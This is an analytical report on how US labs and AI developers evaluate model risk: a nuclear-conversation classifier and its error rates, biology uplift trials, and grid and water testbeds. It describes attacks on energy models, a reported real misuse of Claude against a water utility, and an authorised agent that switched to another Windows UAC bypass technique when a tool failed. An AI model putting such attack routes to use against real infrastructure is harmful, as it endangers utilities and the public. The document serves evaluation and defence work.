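The classifier assesses what a user seems to be trying to do, so someone who asks alarming questions should trigger it even if Claude's answers are useless. The red teaming, by contrast, examined what the model could reveal. A company might want such a monitor whatever the red teaming found, so the classifier's existence doesn't show that the NNSA found anything dangerous in Claude's replies.

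### What the test figures show

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios corrected its story *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* to explain that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as harmless, not harmless conversations as harmful.

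Anthropic did not publish the split between concerning and harmless prompts, but anyone can work it out from the percentages. Every error was a missed concerning prompt. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the misses come to 5.2% of *c*, and they must also equal the overall error rate of 3.8%:

0.052 × *c* = 0.038, so *c* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were concerning, so a test of 300 would include roughly 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones. (The smallest whole numbers that fit all the published figures are 12 misses among about 230 concerning prompts, plus 80 to 90 harmless prompts.) The calculation assumes that the published percentages cover all the prompts FedScoop counted.

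The test's unusual mix of prompts makes "96% accuracy" hard to interpret. A program that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73%. On real conversations, almost all of which are harmless, a program that never flagged anything would score well above 99% and be useless. The test's overall accuracy therefore does not carry over to real use, and the two error rates have to be examined separately.

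The classifier missed 12 of about 230 prompts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 91% to 97% for its detection rate. Even at the low end, it would catch about nine in ten prompts like those in the test.

The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 80 of the prompts were harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. This is the upper limit on the error rate at the 95% confidence level when no errors are observed. For 80 prompts, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75%.

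A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of making no such errors in the test. The true false-positive rate could be far lower, but the test was too small to establish that.

Even that limit is somewhat optimistic, because the rule assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the conversations the classifier will process. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, so many were probably similar, and 80 similar prompts provide less evidence than 80 unrelated ones. The company also adjusted the classifier between rounds. If it reused earlier prompts in the final round, the score would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

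A false positive rate of a few per cent would matter a great deal in use, because real attempts to develop a weapon must be extremely rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning. (The figure of 100 is invented, as Anthropic has given no estimate.) At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch 95 of the 100. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag, and how large a test would be needed to rule out a higher false positive rate.

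| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real | Harmless prompts needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 37,500 | About 1 in 400 | 80 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

For half of its flags to be correct, Anthropic would need a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate would require an error-free test on some 30,000 harmless prompts. A language model can cheaply write that many questions about reactor coursework and medical isotopes, and most would not need an expert with a clearance to confirm that they were harmless. Experts could spend their scarce time on the borderline cases.

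These rates apply only to conversations about nuclear subjects. Most people ask Claude about code, homework or dinner, and the classifier almost certainly makes fewer mistakes in those conversations. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only sends the conversation to another automated check, but much more if it blocks a student's question or closes an account.

### The classifier on real conversations

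By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier soon produced false positives, which it had not done in the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic prompts do not capture well.

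Another tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A single question about enrichment may look suspicious, but a batch of them in the week of a military strike looks like people following the news. A second check like this can make even a high false positive rate tolerable. In the worst case in the table, a check that cleared 99% of the false flags and none of the real ones would reduce the false flags from 37,500 to 375, and about one in five of the remaining flags would be real.

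Anthropic's later experience with other classifiers suggests that false positives will persist. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards, describes the classifiers that stop people from using Fable for hacking. Anthropic expected these classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests and chose a wider safety margin because the model's hacking abilities had grown.

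The nuclear classifier flagged prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work and did not know the classifier was on. This is a useful blind test because they had no chance to adapt their prompts to the classifier. But their prompts were meant to be alarming, while a person who really wanted a weapon would have good reason to sound like a student and to spread the questions over many conversations.

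Anthropic reported that the classifier "still performed well" on live traffic, but did not say how many conversations it flagged, what share of the flags were real, or how many it was estimated to have missed. Misses are the hardest to count, because someone has to read a sample of the conversations that the classifier passed. Ideally this person would have a security clearance, as the NNSA's experts do. But the arrangement was designed to keep users' conversations away from the government, which most users would want, so Anthropic's uncleared staff probably have to judge the doubtful cases. Anthropic itself decided that the Middle East conversations were harmless, which was surely right, but other cases will be less obvious.

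### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questions what the tests can show in principle, a problem that better statistics would not resolve. If Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal, it would pass a red-team exercise whether or not its safeguards worked, so passing would not be evidence that they work. The same reasoning applies to the classifier, which the AI Now Institute calls "moot" if the model has no such secrets to protect.

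A model might combine public facts into something secret, much as people have. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists without access to classified information to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design.

The case also shows why the testers need clearances. The physicists could not be sure how good their design was until people who knew real weapons judged it. A chatbot's user and the company that built it are in the same position.

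This reply is stronger the better the model reasons. Khlaaf's objection probably described Claude 3 Sonnet fairly well, but it fits current models less well. Anthropic reports that its September 2026 models are better at mathematical and scientific reasoning, including on novel problems, and a model that can do new science can do more than repeat its training data. The case for secret testing is therefore stronger than when the NNSA began it.

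The reply justifies the testing but includes none of the results. Khlaaf could fairly answer that the public has seen no example, even a heavily censored one, of a model putting together something sensitive.

Khlaaf has also warned of the opposite danger, that AI companies will be given secrets they do not now have. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that an attacker might extract sensitive nuclear knowledge from a model trained on it. They object to OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security because they believe it requires the government to give OpenAI secrets, either as training data or as inputs to its models. They add that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse.

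This is a strong argument for the NNSA's involvement. A company that can't recognise a nuclear secret can't remove it from its training data or spot it in a reply, so someone else has to. The arrangement with Anthropic also partly addresses the concern about inputs, because the model went into the government's environment and the indicators came out in a form the agency had approved for sharing. Typing a secret into a model doesn't change its parameters, but a model later trained on a record of the conversations could learn the secret. The safety of the exercise therefore depends on who keeps those records.

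Guerra and Khlaaf are also sceptical of safeguards in general. They cite research showing that attacks built for one model can work on others, and conclude that determined users can get around any guardrail. A separate classifier makes this harder, because the attacker has to get a useful answer from Claude while making the conversation look innocent to the classifier. The published test doesn't show how much harder, because the company's account does not describe any attempts to disguise its concerning prompts.

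### Other developers and newer models

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the classifier and promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name any other developer that had taken up the offer.

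The software is the easy part because all the large companies already run classifiers. A developer would also need the NNSA's indicators and, to repeat the validation, some of its experts' time. A classifier protects only the service it runs on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, so the only useful test for those models comes before release.

Anthropic's safety documents now give nuclear risk less prominence than before. An earlier system card had a chapter on "CBRN evaluations", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The corresponding chapter of the September 2026 card is titled "CB evaluations". Its risk thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons, and no heading in the table of contents mentions nuclear weapons.

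After this change, readers can no longer turn to a section on nuclear risk to find out whether government experts examined a particular model. The change does not mean that the NNSA has stopped testing or that Anthropic has stopped caring about the risk. The company may think that chemical and biological weapons deserve more attention, because building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. It may also prefer to leave nuclear questions to the government, and either reason would be defensible.

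### The order of February 2026

When the testing became public in November 2024, Axios questioned whether it would survive the change of president. The testing continued, and the classifier appeared seven months into Trump's term. A dispute over another issue later threatened the work.

Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department demanded access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), the standoff came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States.

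Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and announced that military contractors could not have any commercial dealings with the company. This was potentially serious for the laboratories, which are run by contractors and do work for the military. Some were also Anthropic customers. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers.

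Read literally, Trump's order covered both scientists who use Claude to write code and weapons experts who test it for dangerous knowledge. But a government that distrusts a company has more reason to test its models, and millions of people kept using Claude regardless of what federal agencies did. The order could easily have exempted safety testing.

In early March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the red teaming or the classifier. The department does not appear to have announced the outcome, so it is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude.

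Some intelligence agencies continued to work with Anthropic after the order. In June, less than four months after the president had told agencies to stop using the company's models, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test secure government computer systems using its Mythos model. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Mythos identified certain weaknesses within hours, though the official cautioned that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. The exercise is poor evidence about the NNSA, because the agencies were looking for holes in their own defences rather than testing the model's knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which allows classified tests, offered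 another possible route for the NNSA's experts.

The six months ran out at the end of August with the matter unresolved. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The disagreement puts the Energy Department in an awkward position because its agreement on AI testing is with Lutnick's department, but its weapons laboratories serve the military.

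Anthropic runs the classifier on its own service, so an order to federal agencies can't switch it off. But its indicators came from red teaming that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and stronger models may give people new ways to seek help that those indicators don't cover. Anthropic can retrain the classifier at any time, but only the government's experts can tell the company which new signs to look for.

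## Experiments on what beginners can do with AI in a biology laboratory

The NNSA keeps the results of its nuclear red teaming secret, but Los Alamos has published results from a biology experiment. It asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to make bacteria produce a harmless substance. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The ChatGPT group did somewhat better, but ten people are far too few to show that ChatGPT was the reason. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial with 153 people and found no clear benefit from AI in laboratory work. A study led by the company Scale AI found a large benefit, but on computer-based questions rather than laboratory work.

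### Knowledge and skill

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such tests measure what a model knows, but a person at the bench also needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or notice that cells are unhealthy. OpenAI (2024) gave the example of mass spectrometry, a way to identify molecules by their mass, whose steps are much easier to write out than to perform correctly on a real sample.

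A test score can therefore overstate or understate how much a model would help a beginner. A model that knows a lot of virology may be little help to someone who doesn't notice that a sample has spoiled. Or it may help a great deal by answering basic questions that the test left out.

An uplift experiment tests the person and the model together. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and an AI model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in dexterity, patience and schooling, so if their results differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI. The control group gets the internet because, as Anthropic argues, AI should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. Without a control group, researchers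 couldn't tell whether a 60% success rate meant that the AI had taught beginners biology or that the task was easy.

Researchers express uplift as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. If 5% of the control group and 10% of the AI group succeed, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The odds ratio divides the AI group's ratio of successes to failures by the control group's, (10/90) ÷ (5/95), which is about 2.1. The ratio and the odds ratio are close when success is rare but differ more as it becomes common.

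### The agreement with OpenAI

Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their partnership on 10 July 2024. Both cited Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was then in force, as a reason for the laboratories to help evaluate frontier models. Earlier experiments had used written tasks, in which GPT-4 gave people only a mild advantage, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). The new study would take place in a laboratory and use GPT-4o, which could process speech and camera images and reply aloud, so a beginner could show it equipment instead of describing it. OpenAI planned to test experts as well as beginners.

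A new group at Los Alamos was to lead the work, study the benefits and risks of AI, and promote its secure use. OpenAI called it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, and Los Alamos called it the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (both shortened to AIRTAG). Nick Generous, who spoke for the group in 2024, is one of the study's four authors, but the paper lists him under the laboratory's National Security AI Office.

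Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. The arrangement was fairly independent, although the laboratory also runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer.

### The pilot study

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked their volunteers to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took about three days. It is common in biological research, safe for beginners, and draws on some of the skills that a malicious person might need. Everyone received the same description, materials and equipment, and worked separately while staff watched. The ChatGPT group typed questions to o1, an early reasoning model, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode. Each volunteer could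 try twice.

| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The paper's text credits the control group with one success on the second attempt, but its table of individual results shows two, which agrees with the total of three.)

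Eight of the nine failed attempts ended at the same stage, on the second day. One volunteer in each group finished every step but made no detectable proinsulin, so a study that counted only completed steps would have recorded both volunteers as successes.

Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. Four people finished on the first attempt, and if ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more would have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

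The second attempts are harder to interpret because an expert gave brief guidance to people who got stuck. This guidance could include suggesting another prompt, which only the ChatGPT group could use. Someone working alone at home would have no expert to help, so the study may overstate what ChatGPT can do for them.

The laboratory's publicity also made the task sound harder than it was. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a news item published five months before the paper, that the volunteers learned to "produce and purify insulin". The paper is the better source because it sets out the method, and it contradicts both claims. The volunteers made proinsulin, which needs further processing to become insulin, and they did not purify it. They collected the bacteria, which were then tested for traces of the product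 by mass spectrometry. Purification is a separate skill, and the study provides no evidence about whether AI helps beginners with it.

### What the researchers learned about method

The original plan to use voice and video failed in early trials. Volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers named this the "red-button problem" and switched to o1, which seemed to solve it. But o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed volunteers down.

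A protocol that sounds plausible may still fail to grow *E. coli*, and a beginner may spend hours looking for a button that doesn't exist. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that benchmarks almost never capture this kind of failure. The researchers also saw a possible safeguard in it, since a model could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. That would hinder malicious beginners, but also students who don't have the manual.

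The task itself was too easy. Three of the five people without AI finished it, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. They also want later studies to do the following:

- Choose a task that fits an explicit threat, such as one person working alone with little money, and give volunteers only the equipment that this person would have.
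- Divide the task into independent parts, so that someone who fails the first can still try the second.
- Measure results with instruments where possible, and record how people use the AI as carefully as whether they succeed.

Finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic would take many trial runs. The researchers suggest making a realistic task harder instead, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples.

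More controversially, they conclude that tests of statistical significance do not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. This is good advice for a study of ten people but less convincing for a large trial, since random assignment exists to deal with differences between people, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of the size of the effect.

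### How many people a trial needs

Before a trial, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to detect and the chance they want of detecting it, which is called the trial's power. With 80% power, a real difference of the chosen size gives a statistically significant result in four trials out of five. If the success rates are *p*₀ with the internet and *p*₁ with AI, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

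*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed with the internet and 10% with AI:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The trial would need a total of about 860 people to detect that AI had doubled the success rate. The difference between the two rates affects this number most, because the sample-size formula squares that difference.

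| Success with internet | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |

The first row uses the Los Alamos results for first attempts. Even if ChatGPT really did triple the success rate, a study would need about four times as many people as the pilot had to stand a good chance of confirming it. (The formula gives slightly low numbers for groups this small.)

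A pilot is much better at finding common problems. If a fault such as the imaginary red button affects half of all users, the chance that at least one of five volunteers encounters it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If it affects one user in 20, the chance falls to 23%. The Los Alamos pilot could also show, with a single success, that beginners can finish the task without AI. It could not show whether AI helped or by how much.

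The researchers propose basing a study's size on how likely an attacker is to give up after each failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time, they would start with about 100 people in the AI group, to look for a success that happens about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people.

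### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. They attempted five tasks, including three core tasks that represent the main skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Active Site used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

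The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The result surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists among them were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

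Active Site also overestimated how many beginners would succeed, and chose the size of the trial by assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2).

Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at producing the virus (18% against 12%) but worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis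 after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, it makes a fivefold benefit from those models very unlikely, a conclusion the Los Alamos pilot could not have supported.

### The Scale AI study

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, some with AI and some without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each.

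AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, with accuracy rising by a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe it as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure.

On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 28%, beginners without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which the researchers gave everyone the paper containing the main method. This suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding and explaining information.

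The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, beginners with AI scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%.

In the study, 89.6% of the AI users gave no indication that safeguards made it difficult to get sensitive information. The researchers report that these users had little difficulty, but some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting round a refusal.

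### Why the results differ

| | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 153 | 57 |
| Assignment | Random | Random | Ten alternated between AI and no AI; 47 did one or the other |
| Task | Make bacteria produce proinsulin | Five laboratory tasks, three of them core | Eight sets of problems on a computer |
| Time | About three days per attempt | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
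| Main models | ChatGPT o1 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Result without AI | 20% finished first time | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI | 60% finished first time | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy |

The two larger studies used much the same models, so the choice of model can't explain the gap between their results. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Active Site's participants had the less restricted versions and gained less.

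The difference between written and laboratory tasks explains more of it. A beginner can get full marks on a written question by copying the model's answer without understanding it, but laboratory work requires turning that answer into a series of correct actions, and one mistake can ruin a week's work. Active Site's main measure also required success at all three core tasks, so a benefit on only one of them could easily go uncounted. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands.

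The Scale AI study also had a statistical advantage, because its ten non-technical participants each answered many questions, while Active Site got one yes or no from each person after eight weeks. But many answers from ten people are weaker evidence about beginners in general than the number of answers suggests. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, describes both studies as randomised trials, though the ten Scale AI participants switched between the two conditions in a fixed order.

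Faulty planning, as well as lack of skill, caused beginners to fail in the laboratory. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with planning that needs no laboratory skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong components in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. The models had often given them bad advice. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had implied that 56 people had the right materials, which made the practical work look much harder than it was.

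The reason beginners fail affects how much a better model is likely to help them. It may correct an earlier model's mistakes, but it may not help much if the problem is clumsy hands. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The Active Site results give this argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials themselves.

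### Newer models and newer trials

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in all three studies. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the Active Site participants, and that they give better answers to badly worded questions, which beginners tend to ask. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of a group using AI to succeed in 2026, but they made that prediction before the new analysis of the mistakes. If the forecasters are right, a trial of 150 people would have almost no chance of detecting the increase from 5% to 7%.

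No national laboratory appears to have published a newer or larger biology trial. Time is one obstacle. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR proposes a large trial every six months, with quicker tests for each model released in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a large trial to find exactly where AI helps, then building a test of those points that researchers can give to every new model.

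Money is a smaller obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, a trial with the 860 people needed to tell 5% from 10% would cost $10.7 million, slightly more than the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The real cost would be lower because many expenses do not grow with the number of participants. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Los Alamos already has laboratories, safety staff and a board that reviews research on people, but running a trial for hundreds of beginners is different work from maintaining warheads. Governments can also pay others to run trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a hacking trial with 157 people that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned.

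People with some training in biology may be the most important group to test. OpenAI promised in 2024 to test them, but the pilot left them out. They can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, so they may gain more from AI than beginners do. They are harder to recruit than undergraduates, but Los Alamos employs many of them.

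## Testbeds for AI in power grids and other critical systems

Researchers can test AI on power grids and water plants much faster than Active Site could run its biology trial, which took months because people had to learn skills at a bench. A computer can simulate most of the equipment and reset it after each run. In 2026 Lawrence Livermore opened two testbeds for the energy industry, Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, but no results from either appear to be public. The best-documented test of this kind took place at Pacific Northwest, where an AI agent attacked a model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that the agent did weeks of work in three hours.

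### How a testbed works

Testers start with a copy of the real system, made of software, physical equipment or both. They connect an AI model to it, run scripted events such as a storm or a cyberattack, and record what happens. On a simulated grid, they might disconnect a transmission line, let the AI reroute the power and check whether any other line overloads. They can then reset the grid and repeat the same events with a different model.

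*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a published benchmark for AI agents that carry out grid studies, shows how such a test can be scored. In its pilot, the agent looks for pairs of components whose simultaneous failure would overload the rest of the network. The standard test network has 39 nodes and 46 lines and transformers, which make 1,035 possible pairs. The agent is allowed a fixed number of checks, so it must choose which pairs to examine. (A computer could easily check every pair in this network, but a grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million.) Engineering calculations hidden from the agent then test its claims. The pilot distinguished agents that found real problems from those that picked pairs at random or gave answers without evidence. It also showed which agents stopped too early and which could find a remedy for a problem they had discovered.

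A question-and-answer test would miss most of this. A model might correctly explain why engineers worry about double failures, then waste its checks, misread a tool's output or report a problem it never verified. Written questions also don't change in response to what the model does, as conditions on a grid do after each action.

The Energy Department uses the word "testbed" more broadly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories. Teams mainly use these testbeds to develop and test computer hardware and applications, though some also use them for red teaming.

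### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Lawrence Livermore built both of its testbeds with CESER, the Energy Department's office for energy security and cybersecurity. The table draws on two 2026 announcements from the department, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* and *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*.

| | Mjölnir | Stormbreaker |
|---|---|---|
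| Announced | 14 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| Setting | Energy operations, planning and grid management | Power systems and the computers that control physical equipment |
| Models | AI models that users upload | Language models and AI agents |
| Tests | Attacks on the AI model | Changes to the agent's set-up; tasks of increasing difficulty |
| Measures | Unsafe behaviour, leaks of data, performance during failures | How performance changes with the set-up, and where it breaks down |
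| Intended users | Utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories and other qualified organisations | Much the same groups |
| Published results | None known | None known |

Mjölnir treats the AI model as the target. For example, an attacker might alter a few meter readings to make a model's forecast of electricity demand too low, or query the model repeatedly to extract customers' data. Mjölnir lets users run these two general kinds of attack, manipulation and extraction, and see their effect on an energy application. It also measures each model's vulnerability in the same way, so a utility can compare products before buying one. The department has not published the list of attacks or the scoring formula.

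The utilities that need this help most may find it hard to use. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that large utilities can try out AI tools on their own testbeds or with research institutions. Small utilities often buy products with AI built in and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. A small utility may therefore have no model of its own to upload and would depend on its vendor to upload one. The report found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector, so a vendor's main reason to take part is customer demand.

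Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. An agent's performance depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and the system it works on. An ordinary benchmark varies only the model, giving each one the same fixed tasks. With "configuration transfer", testers change one or more of the other factors and measure the effect. For example, they could give the same agent the same task with and without a network-scanning program.

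At Argonne, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) found in *EAIRA* that GPT-4 generally predicted the properties of molecules less accurately when they rewrote the same molecules in a different but equivalent notation. A single score on a fixed test would not have revealed this weakness.

Stormbreaker's other method, "limit discovery", makes a scenario harder until the model fails. This gives more information than a pass-or-fail result, because two models that pass the same easy test may fail at very different levels of difficulty. Testers still need several attempts at each level, because a model may fail once at a level it can sometimes pass. If a model passes the hardest level, testers know only that its limit is higher.

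Operators can use Stormbreaker to study AI as a defender or as an attacker. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that an unknown group had used Claude in an attempt to take over a local water utility in Mexico, during a campaign from December 2025 to February 2026. According to Dragos, the security firm that investigated, Claude identified the utility's control systems and began to work out routes into them without prior information specific to such systems. The NSA's classified benchmark measures general hacking ability, but a test on simulated grid equipment could show whether a model can also cause physical disruption.

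### An attack on a model water plant

In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 for "adversary emulation", in which defenders rebuild a known attack and run it against their own system to test whether their defences stop it. A complex attack may have 100 steps, so rebuilding one can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

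The laboratory built an agent, called ALOHA, that combines Claude with tools for acting on computer networks. It works alongside Caldera, an open-source program that automates parts of a simulated attack. The test went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers described an attack to ALOHA in plain English.
2. ALOHA turned the description into a chain of more than 100 steps.
3. It ran the attack on a model of a water treatment plant, which the laboratory manages for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
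4. When a step failed, ALOHA looked for another way to do it.

Defenders can then strengthen the plant's protections and have ALOHA attack again.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives an example of the fourth step. The researchers had supplied a tool for bypassing User Account Control, a Windows security feature, but the tool was unreliable. When it failed in one run, Claude switched to a different known technique. A written test could have shown that Claude knew both techniques, but not that it would notice the failure and switch.

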